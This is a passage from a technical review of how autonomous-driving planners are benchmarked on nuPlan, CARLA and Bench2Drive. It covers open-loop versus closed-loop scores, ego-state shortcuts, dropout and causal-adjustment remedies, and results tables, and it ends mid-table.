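$$w_t^{\text{hybrid}} = w_t^{\text{closed}} + \mathbb{1}[t > C]\,\phi_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the waypoint at time $t$ and $\phi_t$ is the correction, which comes from a small network trained to predict the human's path. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[t > C]$ equals 1 after time $C$ and 0 before it. Dauner and colleagues tried several values of $C$:

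| Corrections begin after | Open-loop | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 87 | 58 |
| 2 s | 84 | 92 |
| 2.5 s | 84 | 92 |
| 3 s | 72 | 92 |

With $C$ set to two seconds, the open-loop score is twice PDM-Closed's 42, but the car drives exactly as before. The controller uses only the first two seconds of the plan, and the planner replaces the rest before the car reaches it. The open-loop score covers all eight seconds.

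Correcting the first two seconds as well raises the open-loop score by 3 points and lowers the closed-loop score by 34. Dauner and colleagues suggest that tests of how well a planner predicts the human's path should cover only a short horizon, such as two seconds. Their own result is a reason for caution, since corrections within those two seconds caused the 34-point drop.

The distinction mattered in the 2023 nuPlan challenge, where the organisers ranked 25 teams by the average of the open-loop score and the two closed-loop scores. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won with 90, ahead of teams with 87 and 85. On Val14, PDM-Hybrid also averages 90, while PDM-Closed averages 76. If the challenge scores had followed the same pattern, PDM-Closed, which drives the same way but lacks the open-loop corrections, would have finished behind both of those teams.

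All the leading entries combined a learned forecast with hand-written rules or an optimiser. Karnchanachari and colleagues concluded that learned planners needed such post-processing to drive well in closed loop.

### How far the negative correlation holds

Dauner and colleagues describe the two scores as negatively correlated. Across the six planners in their table other than PDM-Hybrid, the correlation between the open-loop score and the closed-loop score with reactive traffic is −0.92. Adding PDM-Hybrid, which does well on both, weakens it to −0.55, a large change that is possible because the table has so few planners.

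In March 2024, Karnchanachari and colleagues published scores for four planners of their own (multiplied here by 100):

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line at constant speed | 22 | 32 | 37 |
| IDM | 30 | 73 | 76 |
| Raster planner (learned) | 52 | 47 | 46 |
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 90 | 68 | 67 |

IDM again drives best despite a poor open-loop score. But UrbanDriver beats the other learned planner on all three scores, and the correlation across the four planners is weakly positive. UrbanDriver drives much better here than in Dauner and colleagues' test, where it scored 50 with reactive traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained it with altered examples and multi-step predictions to prepare it for its own mistakes. The way Dauner and colleagues trained it may therefore explain much of its deficit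 against IDM in their test.

A second experiment is more favorable to the open-loop score. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver only on drives from Las Vegas and tested it in all four cities. Its open-loop scores were 91 in Las Vegas, 57 in Boston, 41 in Pittsburgh and 28 in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. Its closed-loop scores ranked the cities in the same order, so the open-loop score correctly showed where the planner would do worse. Karnchanachari and colleagues still call the relation between the two scores relatively weak, because the gap between them was much larger in Las Vegas than elsewhere.

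The evidence therefore supports the claim that open-loop scores are unreliable for comparing planners of different designs, but not that open-loop and closed-loop scores are negatively correlated in general. For example, PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid drive identically, but their open-loop scores differ by 42 points.

### Is the closed-loop test fair?

Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that the reactive setting may favour the IDM planner, because the surrounding vehicles follow nearly the same rule. Replayed traffic avoids this problem, and IDM and PDM-Closed score almost the same with it as with reactive traffic. Dauner and colleagues find replayed vehicles too aggressive, because they ignore the ego vehicle, and IDM vehicles too passive. The rule-based planners lead with both kinds of traffic.

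Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, tested the objection by replacing the IDM vehicles with a learned model of human drivers. They used an ordinary set of scenes and a hard one:

| Planner | Ordinary, IDM traffic | Ordinary, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDM | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
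| Urban Driver | 60.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| GC-PGP | 56.5 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Recorded human path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The rule-based planners' scores fell, while most of the learned planners' scores rose. On the hard scenes, Diffusion Planner, a newer planner trained by imitation, overtook PDM-Closed. So IDM traffic had given the rule-based planners an advantage.

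The new traffic may instead favour planners that imitate humans. Peng and colleagues simulate only the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle and replay the rest. Their traffic model is trained on recorded driving, so its vehicles should also stay close to what human drivers did. The recorded human path scores 94.3 on the ordinary scenes, even though it can't react to anything.

Even in this traffic, IDM and PDM-Closed drive better than Urban Driver and GC-PGP, whose open-loop scores on Val14 were about twice as high. IDM beats Urban Driver by less than 2 points on the hard scenes, but the mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop scores doesn't depend on IDM traffic.

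PDM-Closed also benefits from choosing its plans with a close copy of the test's scoring formula, so its score of 92 partly measures how well it optimises that formula. Plain IDM has no such copy and still beat the learned planners in Dauner and colleagues' test. This advantage therefore explains PDM-Closed's high score better than it explains the learned planners' weaker results.

interPlan, a set of 80 altered nuPlan scenes with construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians, shows how specialised PDM-Closed is. Its score there is about 42, while IDM scores 31 and PDM-Open 25. PDM-Closed doesn't change lanes, which several of these scenes require. A variant called SPDM reaches 63.7 with 60 proposals per step, at a small cost on Val14.

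### Where learned planners stand in 2026

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained a planner by reinforcement learning that scored within 2 points of PDM-Closed. Gigaflow, a planner trained by self-play, in which copies of the planner learn by driving among one another, had already scored higher than PDM-Closed when *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) did so with the same kind of training. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combined PDM-Closed with FlowDrive, a planner trained by imitation, and selected the better plan at each step.

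| Planner | Method | Val14, reactive traffic | Val14, replayed traffic | interPlan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TerraZero | Reinforcement learning | 94.2 | – | 70.9 |
| Mosaic | Imitation and rules | 94.2 | 95.6 | 54.1 |
| Gigaflow | Reinforcement learning | 93.8 | – | – |
| FlowDrive with PDM scoring | Imitation and rules | 93.0 | 94.8 | 44.1 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 92.8 | 41.2 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 91.3 | – |
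| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.4 | 91.2 | 37.0 |
| PlannerRFT | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 84.5 | 90.0 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.4 | 89.9 | 24.7 |

In reactive traffic, no planner in the table trained only by imitation comes within 6 points of PDM-Closed. The two learned planners that beat it without rules use reinforcement learning and no human demonstrations. Planners trained by imitation have still improved a great deal since 2023, and in replayed traffic FlowDrive scores less than 2 points below PDM-Closed.

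Imitation planners also lose about 6 to 8 points when the traffic becomes reactive, while CaRL and PDM-Closed lose less than 1. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that imitation planners have trouble adapting because they were trained only on recorded traffic. But the reactive vehicles, which are controlled by IDM, also behave unlike human drivers, and Diffusion Planner gained 5 points when Peng and colleagues replaced them. The simulator therefore causes part of Diffusion Planner's deficit in reactive traffic.

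Training by reinforcement learning gives a planner direct experience of the situations that its own driving produces. It also lets the designer choose a reward close to the test's score. CaRL's reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the share of the route completed in that step, each $p_{i,t}$ is a penalty factor between 0 and 1 for faults such as speeding, and $T$ is a further penalty for ending the drive with a serious violation such as a collision. (On nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues add a bonus for continuing to drive safely after the route is complete.) The formula resembles nuPlan's own score, so part of the objection to PDM-Closed applies to CaRL as well. TerraZero's result on interPlan is better evidence of general ability, although Wu and colleagues trained it on generated scenes with similar hazards and adjusted its driving style for each benchmark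 without retraining.

The ranking also depends on the scenes. On a hard set of scenes with replayed traffic, PlannerRFT scores 77.2 and PDM-Closed 65.1, according to figures collected in *ExecDiffuser* (2026). With reactive traffic on the same set, PDM-Closed leads again, 75.2 to 72.2. *ExecDiffuser*'s own planner averages 85.6 over six combinations of scenes and traffic, about 1 point more than PDM-Closed.

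Score differences of a point or less among the top planners mean little. Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 collisions that nuPlan still counted as Mosaic's fault and judged that the benchmark was at fault in 12. In five of these, the simulation began in a collision or too late to avoid one. If all 12 scenes scored zero, they would lower Mosaic's Val14 score by about 1.1 points, more than the 0.4-point difference between TerraZero and Gigaflow.

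Other groups may also find the self-play results hard to reproduce. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained planners in a similar way to Gigaflow and tested them in the CARLA and Waymax simulators. Their planners fell short of Gigaflow's results, partly because they had learned to exploit the reward at traffic lights.

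## Removing or restricting the ego-state input

The planners compared on nuPlan differ in many ways, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the ego state. In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained one network several times and changed only its information about the car's own motion.

Cheng and colleagues' network is a transformer, a design that uses attention to weigh each input against the others. It receives the map, the traffic lights and the last two seconds of other road users' movement, and outputs an eight-second path that no rule or optimiser corrects afterwards. They tested it on 280 ordinary nuPlan scenes and 280 hard ones. To find the hard ones, they ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each of 14 types and kept the 20 lowest-scoring scenes of each type.

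### One network with different inputs

Two versions of the network receive the car's past motion. One processes it with the same module as other road users' motion, and the other uses a separate module. The remaining four versions receive only current readings, starting with position and heading. Because the coordinates are centred on the car, position and heading show where it is relative to the road and traffic but not whether it is moving.

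These are the scores on the ordinary scenes:

| Ego input | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past motion, shared module | 90.20 | 56.50 | 56.28 |
| Past motion, separate module | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 |
| Position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |
| + speed | 86.42 | 81.32 | 75.75 |
| + acceleration | 87.71 | 81.76 | 74.51 |
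| + steering angle | 88.45 | 83.32 | 77.52 |

The version with the best open-loop score does 25 points worse in replayed traffic than the version with the worst open-loop score. De Haan and colleagues looked for this symptom of causal confusion.

The current readings have a less regular effect. Adding speed lowers the score in replayed traffic by almost 5 points, but then adding acceleration and steering angle raises it by 2. If each reading simply gave the network another shortcut, the score should have kept falling.

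The hard scenes complicate the pattern further:

| Ego input | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past motion, shared module | 88.25 | 48.60 | 51.32 |
| Past motion, separate module | 86.77 | 51.98 | 49.34 |
| Position and heading only | 71.43 | 68.44 | 63.14 |
| + speed | 82.30 | 68.15 | 62.51 |
| + acceleration | 84.54 | 68.67 | 54.91 |
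| + steering angle | 85.93 | 65.15 | 55.99 |

The planner again drives worst when it is given past motion. In replayed traffic, adding speed and acceleration makes no real difference. The three scores are within about half a point of each other, and a single scene dropping from a perfect score to zero would lower the average by 0.36. In reactive traffic, adding speed lowers the score by less than a point, while adding acceleration lowers it by almost 8.

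In Dauner and colleagues' comparison, PlanCNN, which also plans without ego state, similarly has a modest open-loop score but drives better than most of the other learned planners. This result is weaker evidence because PlanCNN also differs from those planners in its architecture.

Cheng and colleagues looked for the cause by altering a reading, much as Li and colleagues did with VAD's speed. In a left turn, they changed the steering angle from 0.15 to 0.5 radians (about 9 to 29 degrees), and the version with all the readings then planned a path off the road. This test is less ambiguous than altering the speed because a driver can straighten the wheel in about a second, so the current steering angle hardly limits an eight-second path. The path should have started differently and then returned to the lane. However, this is only one hand-picked case.

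### Dropping readings at random

A developer can also keep the ego state but make it unreliable during training. The precedent is ChauffeurNet, a planner that Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale published in 2018. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, ChauffeurNet received the car's past motion as part of a top-down picture of the scene, and its training randomly removed that part. When the past motion was missing, the network had to predict the human driver's path from the rest of the picture.

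Cheng and colleagues applied the idea to the current readings with a module they call a state dropout encoder. It works in four steps:

1. A separate linear layer turns each state variable into a token, which is a list of learned numbers. A further code added to the token marks which variable it represents.
2. During training, the module removes each token at random with a fixed probability. It never removes position or heading.
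3. A learned query compares itself with the remaining tokens and forms a weighted average of them.
4. The rest of the network receives this average as its description of the ego vehicle.

In standard attention notation, the third step computes

$$z = \sum_{i \in K} \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \in K}\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $K$ is the set of tokens that remain, $q$ is the query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are two learned versions of token $i$, and $d$ is the length of $q$. The weights add up to 1 however many tokens are missing. This has an advantage over replacing a missing reading with zero, because the network could mistake a zero for a stationary car.

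When the planner is driving, the module keeps every token. The final planner, PlanTF, uses all six variables (two for position, then heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle) and a removal probability of 0.75. If the removals are independent, speed, acceleration and steering angle are all missing from $0.75^3 \approx 42\%$ of the training examples, and all three are present in fewer than 2%.

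| | Open-loop | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic | Hard, replayed | Hard, reactive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 | 68.44 | 63.14 |
| Six variables | 88.55 | 83.19 | 74.79 | 67.57 | 58.99 |
| Six variables with dropout | 87.07 | 86.48 | 80.59 | 72.68 | 61.70 |

Applying dropout to the ego-state input raises the closed-loop score by 3.3 points in replayed traffic and 5.8 points in reactive traffic, but lowers the open-loop score by 1.5 points. It also makes the end of the planned path less sensitive to the ego-state readings.

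The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of scores for the six-variable network without dropout. The network scored 83.32 in replayed traffic and 77.52 in reactive traffic in the input study, but 83.19 and 74.79 in this comparison. Cheng and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may come from separate training runs. The gain in reactive traffic is only 3.1 points when measured from the input study's score.

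The network trained with dropout outperforms the one that receives only position and heading mainly in open loop. In closed loop, it scores slightly higher on the ordinary scenes, clearly higher on the hard scenes in replayed traffic and slightly lower on the hard scenes in reactive traffic. With a removal probability of 0.25, the score in replayed traffic was 81.70, lower than without dropout, and at 0.5 it was 83.71. Nearly all of the gain from dropout therefore appears at 0.75, where the network often trains without any reading of the vehicle's motion.

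### Why perturbed training data helped only some versions

Dropout targets shortcuts. The standard treatment for distribution shift is to train on artificially disturbed examples. Each version Cheng and colleagues tried adds up to three steps:

- Perturbation adds random noise to the car's current state and smooths its past path to match.
- Re-centring then redraws the whole scene around the car's new position.
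- Correction replaces the human's path with a computed one that leads back to it from the new position.

The table gives closed-loop scores in replayed traffic on the ordinary scenes:

| Ego input | No perturbation | Perturbation | + re-centring | + correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past motion | 65.84 | – | – | 65.14 |
| Position and heading | 71.86 | 74.28 | 85.99 | 81.35 |
| Position, heading, speed and acceleration | 80.67 | 79.85 | 81.76 | 82.10 |
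| Six variables with dropout | 77.28 | 77.70 | 86.48 | 82.95 |

Re-centring matters because the disturbed training examples would otherwise show the car off-centre, whereas in driving, and so in the test, it is always at the centre of its own coordinates. The computed paths made the two best versions worse, possibly because those paths don't resemble the ones humans drive.

Perturbation trains a planner to use the lane's position to steer back to it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it hardly helps the versions that receive past motion, or speed and acceleration without dropout, because their main fault is extrapolation. A network that produces most of its answer by continuing the car's motion gains little from learning to correct its course from the lane.

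This result helps separate causal confusion from distribution shift. If shift were the only reason the version with past motion drives badly, training it to recover from deviations should have helped, but its score fell by 0.7 points. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the random noise may not resemble the errors this version makes when it drives.

In the same table, adding speed and acceleration to position and heading makes driving worse only after perturbation and re-centring. Without perturbation, the version with speed and acceleration scores almost 9 points higher than the version with only position and heading. The version with past motion is worst under every treatment tested, so the evidence against past motion is much stronger than the evidence against current speed.

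The dropout network's scores without perturbation in this table are identical, in all three tests, to those in the paper's separate table of dropout rates for a network with a rate of zero, so at least one of the labels is probably wrong. The error is more likely to be in the table of dropout rates, because the other scores for networks without dropout are around 83, not 77.

### Separating the scene from the ego state

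In camera-based planners, the ego state can also enter at the BEV stage. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* proposes AdaptiveAD, a version of VAD with two branches. The scene-driven branch builds its BEV grid without the ego state, then detects road users, maps the road and forms a planning decision from the results. The ego-driven branch builds a second grid with the ego state and forms its own decision without detecting road users or mapping the road. A fusion module starts from an average of the scene-driven grid, compares the two decisions and produces the final path.

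The separation leaves the scene-driven branch without the car's motion, so it can't properly align images from different moments, and moving objects blur. To compensate, training makes the branch's grid more like the ego-driven one, which could bring some ego-state information back into the branch. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* argues in its supplement that any leak is negligible because this training concentrates on the areas around other road users, but it doesn't measure the leak.

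On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD has an average L2 error of 0.47 m and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.61 m and 0.28% for a retrained VAD. In turns, the L2 errors are 0.63 m for AdaptiveAD and 0.91 m for VAD. The improvement in L2 error came from starting the fusion with scene features and from an extra mapping task, not from separating the branches. Adding the second branch to the starting model raised the error from 0.57 to 0.62 m, and making the grids similar brought it back to 0.58 m. Separating the branches did reduce the collision rate, which fell from 0.22% to 0.15% with the second branch and to 0.08% with the similar grids.

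### An approximate backdoor adjustment

CausalVAD, from Tang and colleagues, leaves VAD's layout mostly intact and tries to remove misleading associations from its features. It borrows the backdoor adjustment, a method from causal statistics for a situation in which some background factor $Z$ affects both an input $S$ and an outcome $Y$:

$$P(Y \mid do(S)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid S, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

The formula weights each background by how common it is overall, instead of how common it is when $S$ occurs. Suppose $S$ is a braking car nearby, $Y$ is the human driver slowing down, and $Z$ is whether the scene is a junction. Drivers slow for a braking car 90% of the time at junctions and 50% of the time elsewhere. If 80% of the scenes with a braking car are at junctions, drivers in the recordings slow in $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82\%$ of those scenes. If only 20% of all scenes are at junctions,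 the adjusted figure is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 58\%$. The difference is the part of the association that comes from junctions.

A camera-based planner has no labelled list of backgrounds. Tang and colleagues therefore run a trained VAD over the training set and group its internal features into typical patterns: ten for objects, three for map elements and six for road users' motion. They then train CausalVAD from scratch with these patterns fixed. For a feature $S_{in}$, an attention module estimates the part $C$ that the patterns can predict, and the network subtracts it:

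$$S_{clean} = S_{in} - G \otimes C$$

Here $G$ is a learned gate that controls how much of each number to remove. The subtraction assumes that true and misleading influences add up inside the network. Tang and colleagues call the method a tractable approximation and don't claim to prove that it identifies causes.

None of the patterns represents the ego state, so the adjustment could reduce reliance on speed only indirectly, by making the scene features more useful. On nuScenes, CausalVAD has an L2 error of 0.54 m and a collision rate of 0.11%, compared with 0.74 m and 0.44% for VAD-Tiny, the smaller VAD model it is based on.

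### How much the two designs reduce reliance on speed

Both papers repeat Li and colleagues' test with altered speed readings, in open loop on nuScenes and in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive's overall measure is the driving score, where higher is better.

| Planner | L2, true speed (m) | L2, speed set to zero (m) | L2, speed raised by half (m) | Driving score, true speed | Driving score, speed set to zero | Driving score, speed raised by half |
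| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAD | 0.61 | 5.54 | 3.22 | 44.35 | 14.63 | 22.78 |
| AdaptiveAD | 0.47 | 4.08 | 2.74 | 49.47 | 19.91 | 29.88 |
| VAD-Tiny | 0.74 | 6.94 | 4.08 | 42.73 | 12.09 | 20.95 |
| CausalVAD | 0.54 | 4.80 | 3.26 | 49.83 | 18.05 | 28.10 |

When the speed input is set to zero, AdaptiveAD's L2 error rises by 3.61 m and VAD's by 4.93 m. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* stresses that VAD's error increases by over 800%, but AdaptiveAD's increases by 768% because it starts from a smaller error. The errors of CausalVAD and VAD-Tiny also grow by similar factors, to 8.9 and 9.4 times their original values. The new designs have a much larger advantage at an impossible speed reading of 100 m/s, where AdaptiveAD's error is 5.06 m and VAD's is 14.93 m.

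Setting the speed input to zero lowers AdaptiveAD's closed-loop score by 29.6 points and VAD's by 29.7. CausalVAD's score falls by 31.8 points, slightly more than VAD-Tiny's 30.6. The new planners, AdaptiveAD and CausalVAD, keep a larger share of their original scores (40% for AdaptiveAD against 33% for VAD). They also lead when speeds are altered, but they already had most of that lead with true speeds. The evidence that they drive better is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rely less on speed.

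Tang and colleagues describe VAD-Tiny as having no ego-status input, yet its error rises more than ninefold when they alter the speed. The ego state probably still enters at the BEV stage, as Li and colleagues found for the released VAD.

Tang and colleagues also added noise to the planner's internal features. With strong noise in the map features, VAD-Tiny's error rose from 0.74 to 2.35 m, while CausalVAD's rose only from 0.54 to 0.86 m. They take this as evidence that their method removed misleading links. The result could also mean that CausalVAD relies less on the map, which would be a fault.

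### Changing the target instead of the input

*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* locates the problem in the human's path, which varies with driving style and other things that the network can't see. Its planner, PGS, resembles VAD but learns partly from its own perception:

- It learns to choose the left, current or right lane, with the lane nearest the end of the human's path as the correct answer.
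- It learns to follow the centerline. Where a point on the human's path lies close enough to the centerline of the chosen lane, the nearest centerline point replaces it.
- It receives a penalty when its planned position would overlap the predicted position of another road user.

The second change corrects the car's sideways position but mostly keeps the human's timing. When the human slows down, the points on the path lie closer together, and so do the centerline points that replace them. A planner could therefore still learn from these targets to continue at its current speed. The overlap penalty is the change most relevant to braking because it depends on other traffic.

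The evidence is mainly from closed-loop tests. PGS has a driving score of 78.08 on Bench2Drive, compared with 42.35 for VAD-Base, and completes 48.64% of the routes without a collision or other infraction, compared with 15.00%. On the merging and overtaking routes, its average success rate is 54.17%, compared with 14.89% for the same network trained by ordinary imitation. A version trained without an imitation penalty had an open-loop error of 2.89 m, more than three times that of the imitation-trained network, but succeeded on 33.40% of those routes.

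However, the paper never alters or removes the ego state, so these gains can't show that PGS relies on it less. The paper attributes the improvement to better causal reasoning, but a planner that stays nearer the centerline and keeps its distance from traffic would also do better, even if it used speed in the same way as before.

### What a planner loses without its speed

Cheng and colleagues call the version with only position and heading "fundamentally ambiguous". Suppose that in half of the recordings at a green light the car is setting off from rest at 1 m/s², and in the other half it is passing at 10 m/s. After one second the first car has moved 0.5 m and the second 10 m. A planner that can't distinguish these cases might aim for the midpoint, 5.25 m. Reaching that point in one second would require the stationary car to accelerate at 10.5 m/s² and the moving car to brake at 9.5 m/s²,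 both around the limit of tyre grip.

In practice, the speed limit and surrounding traffic narrow the possibilities, and the controller smooths the plan. The ambiguity still shows in the open-loop scores, where the version with only position and heading scores 7 points lower than the six-variable version on ordinary scenes and more than 14 points lower on hard ones.

The closed-loop score may understate the harm of removing ego state, because nuPlan's formula gives comfort little weight. Cheng and colleagues don't report comfort separately, so their results don't show how rough the ride is without a speed reading. A planner can have a high overall score and still give a rough ride, as PGS does. Its comfort score of 12.37 is the lowest of the 11 that *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* lists, although the paper gives no reason to think missing ego state is the cause.

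Some camera-based planners, such as SparseDrive and BridgeAD, learn to estimate the ego state as an extra task. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* objects that a planner can misuse an estimated speed just as it can a measured one. VaVAM's response to repeated video frames illustrates this risk.

The clearest measurement of what the ego state is worth comes from *DriveMLP* (2026), which trained planners on nuPlan with and without it, by imitation and by closed-loop reinforcement learning. The scores are for Val14 with replayed traffic:

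| Planner | Training | Without ego state | With ego state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DriveMLP | Imitation | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Transformer | Imitation | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| DriveMLP | Reinforcement learning | 78.79 | 90.38 |

Including the ego state lowers both imitation scores, though the 1.3-point drop for the small network is too slight to mean much. It raises the score of the planner trained in closed loop by 11.6 points. *DriveMLP* suggests that closed-loop training teaches a planner how speed and planning interact, while imitation may pick up misleading correlations. On this evidence, removing the ego state protects an imitation-trained planner from a fault in its training, but also removes information that a better-trained planner can use.

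## What driving in the CARLA simulator showed

CARLA gives the planner camera images, while nuPlan's simulator gives it exact data about the traffic. Researchers used CARLA to compare offline error with driving quality five years before the dispute over nuScenes.

### Steering error and driving quality

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks on between 0.2 and 80 hours of driving by an automated expert. The networks differed in their training data, depth, loss function and regularisation (techniques that reduce memorisation of training examples). Each received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and output a steering angle.

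Codevilla and colleagues measured the steering error on recorded drives. They then had the networks drive 25 trips in a town and weather that the training data didn't include, and counted the share of trips completed. They repeated both measurements at several stages of training and discarded the worse half of the results on each offline measure. The table gives the strength of the correlation between the offline error and the success rate, ignoring the sign:

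| Offline measure | Recorded images | Correlation with success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared steering error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared steering error | Front camera, expert's steering disturbed | 0.54 |
| Squared steering error | Front and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute steering error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Thresholded relative error | Front camera | 0.64 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |

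A correlation of 0.39 means that the usual squared error accounts for about 15% of the variation in success rate. With the side cameras, it accounts for about 59%. These cameras point 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what the front camera would show if the car had turned away from its lane and needed to steer back. They therefore add some of the situations that a planner's own mistakes would produce.

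The thresholded relative error is the share of samples in which

$$|\hat{a} - a| \ge \alpha |a|$$

where $a$ is the expert's steering angle, $\hat{a}$ is the network's and $\alpha$ is a fixed tolerance. It allows a larger error in a sharp turn than on a straight road and ignores how far an error exceeds the limit. Codevilla and colleagues also tried weighting errors by speed and adding them up over successive moments, since a steady pull to one side is more dangerous than a wobble. To their surprise, neither improved on the plain absolute error.

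They then asked whether a developer could use these measures to choose between networks. In 12 comparisons, each varying one design choice, the network with the lowest squared error was also the best driver six times. Picking at random would have found the best driver four or five times. The network with the lowest thresholded relative error, with a tolerance of 0.1, was the best driver ten times.

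Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The steering record of the network that crashed included a brief but large error in a turn, which hardly affected its average.

The mix of drives also mattered in real video. Codevilla and colleagues tested how well three existing networks could predict, from dashboard recordings, whether the driver would accelerate, brake, or turn left or right. The networks' accuracy ranged from 90.0% to 90.4% on straight driving and from 32.4% to 50.7% in turns. Overall accuracy on a test set like nuScenes, where 87% of samples are on straight roads, would hide most of that difference.

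In the simulator experiments, the expert's rules controlled the throttle and brake, so the study couldn't detect a planner that brakes only once the car is already braking. The study's weak correlations came from steering alone.

### Cars that stop and never restart

A follow-up study led by Codevilla, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), found a fault in how some networks controlled speed. They stopped the car and never started it moving again, which the study calls the "inertia problem".

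A shortcut based on speed would explain this. A driver who waits 30 seconds at a red light produces 300 samples at ten per second, and in nearly all of them the right action is to stay still. A network that has learned to stay still whenever its speed is zero scores well on that recording, where the human driver eventually sets off and the speed input rises. In the simulator, the network controls the car, so staying still keeps the speed at zero and the car never moves.

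The inertia problem became more common as the training data grew. This fits poorly with the view of Spencer and colleagues that causal confusion comes from limited data, though their argument concerns data covering every situation, which extra hours of ordinary driving don't provide. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that more throttle reduces inertia but makes collisions more likely, so it adds the two failure rates together. It counts a trip as an inertia failure if the car is almost stationary for at least 15 seconds before time runs out.

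### How Bench2Drive scores a drive

The usual CARLA tests had long routes, which made it hard to compare weak planners because nearly all of them failed. *AdaWM* (2025) reports that routes on CARLA's second public leaderboard are 7 to 10 km long. Bench2Drive, released in 2024, uses 220 routes of about 150 m. Each contains one hazard or difficult manoeuvre, such as a sudden stop by the car in front, and there are five routes for each of the 44 types.

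Most groups train on the benchmark's base set of 1,000 recorded clips. The driver in these clips is Think2Drive, a planner trained by reinforcement learning with direct access to the simulator's data. The benchmark's open-loop test compares plans with Think2Drive's path. As *iPad* (2025) explains, this test averages the L2 error over two seconds, so the figures aren't comparable with the three-second errors on nuScenes.

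In closed loop, the success rate is the share of routes that the planner finishes in time without an infraction. The driving score gives partial credit:

$$DS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_j p_{i,j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of routes, $RC_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, and $p_{i,j}$ is a factor below 1 for each infraction. Suppose a collision has a factor of 0.6 and running a red light has a factor of 0.7. A car that does both and then reaches the end scores $100 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 42$. A planner that finished every route but hit something once on each would have a driving score of 60, so the success rate is the better guide to whether it can drive.

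### AD-MLP in closed loop

Zhai and colleagues had predicted that a planner without cameras couldn't drive in the real world. The first Bench2Drive results, which Hamdan, Sima and colleagues (2025) reprint in *ETA*, support them as far as a simulator can:

| Planner | Driving score | Success rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AD-MLP | 18.05 | 0.00 |
| VAD | 42.35 | 15.00 |
| UniAD | 45.81 | 16.36 |
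| TCP-traj | 59.90 | 30.00 |

AD-MLP didn't complete a single route without an infraction. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, list its results by skill: 0% for merging, overtaking, emergency braking and giving way, and 4.35% for traffic signs. (The last figure conflicts with an overall success rate of zero, so it may come from a separate run.)

UniAD and VAD drive better than AD-MLP in CARLA, even though AD-MLP had matched them on nuScenes. The nuScenes test therefore did not detect a real difference between the planners. It also made UniAD and VAD look more capable than they are, since both fail about five routes in six. TCP-traj, which uses only a front view and the ego state, completes almost twice as many routes as either.

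On Bench2Drive, UniAD has an open-loop error of 0.73 m and VAD has one of 0.91 m. UniAD also has the higher driving score, so both tests rank it above VAD, but it succeeded on only three more routes (36 against 33).

### A benchmark on which AD-MLP fails both tests

*DriveE2E* replaces Bench2Drive's invented traffic with recordings. Cameras mounted above 15 junctions in Beijing filmed more than 100 hours of traffic, and the researchers rebuilt the junctions and 800 short scenes in CARLA. They trained five planners on 400 of the scenes and tested them both ways:

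| Planner | L2 error at 1 s (m) | L2 error at 2 s (m) | Average (m) | Driving score | Success rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AD-MLP | 4.98 | 11.75 | 8.36 | 29.01 | 1.0 |
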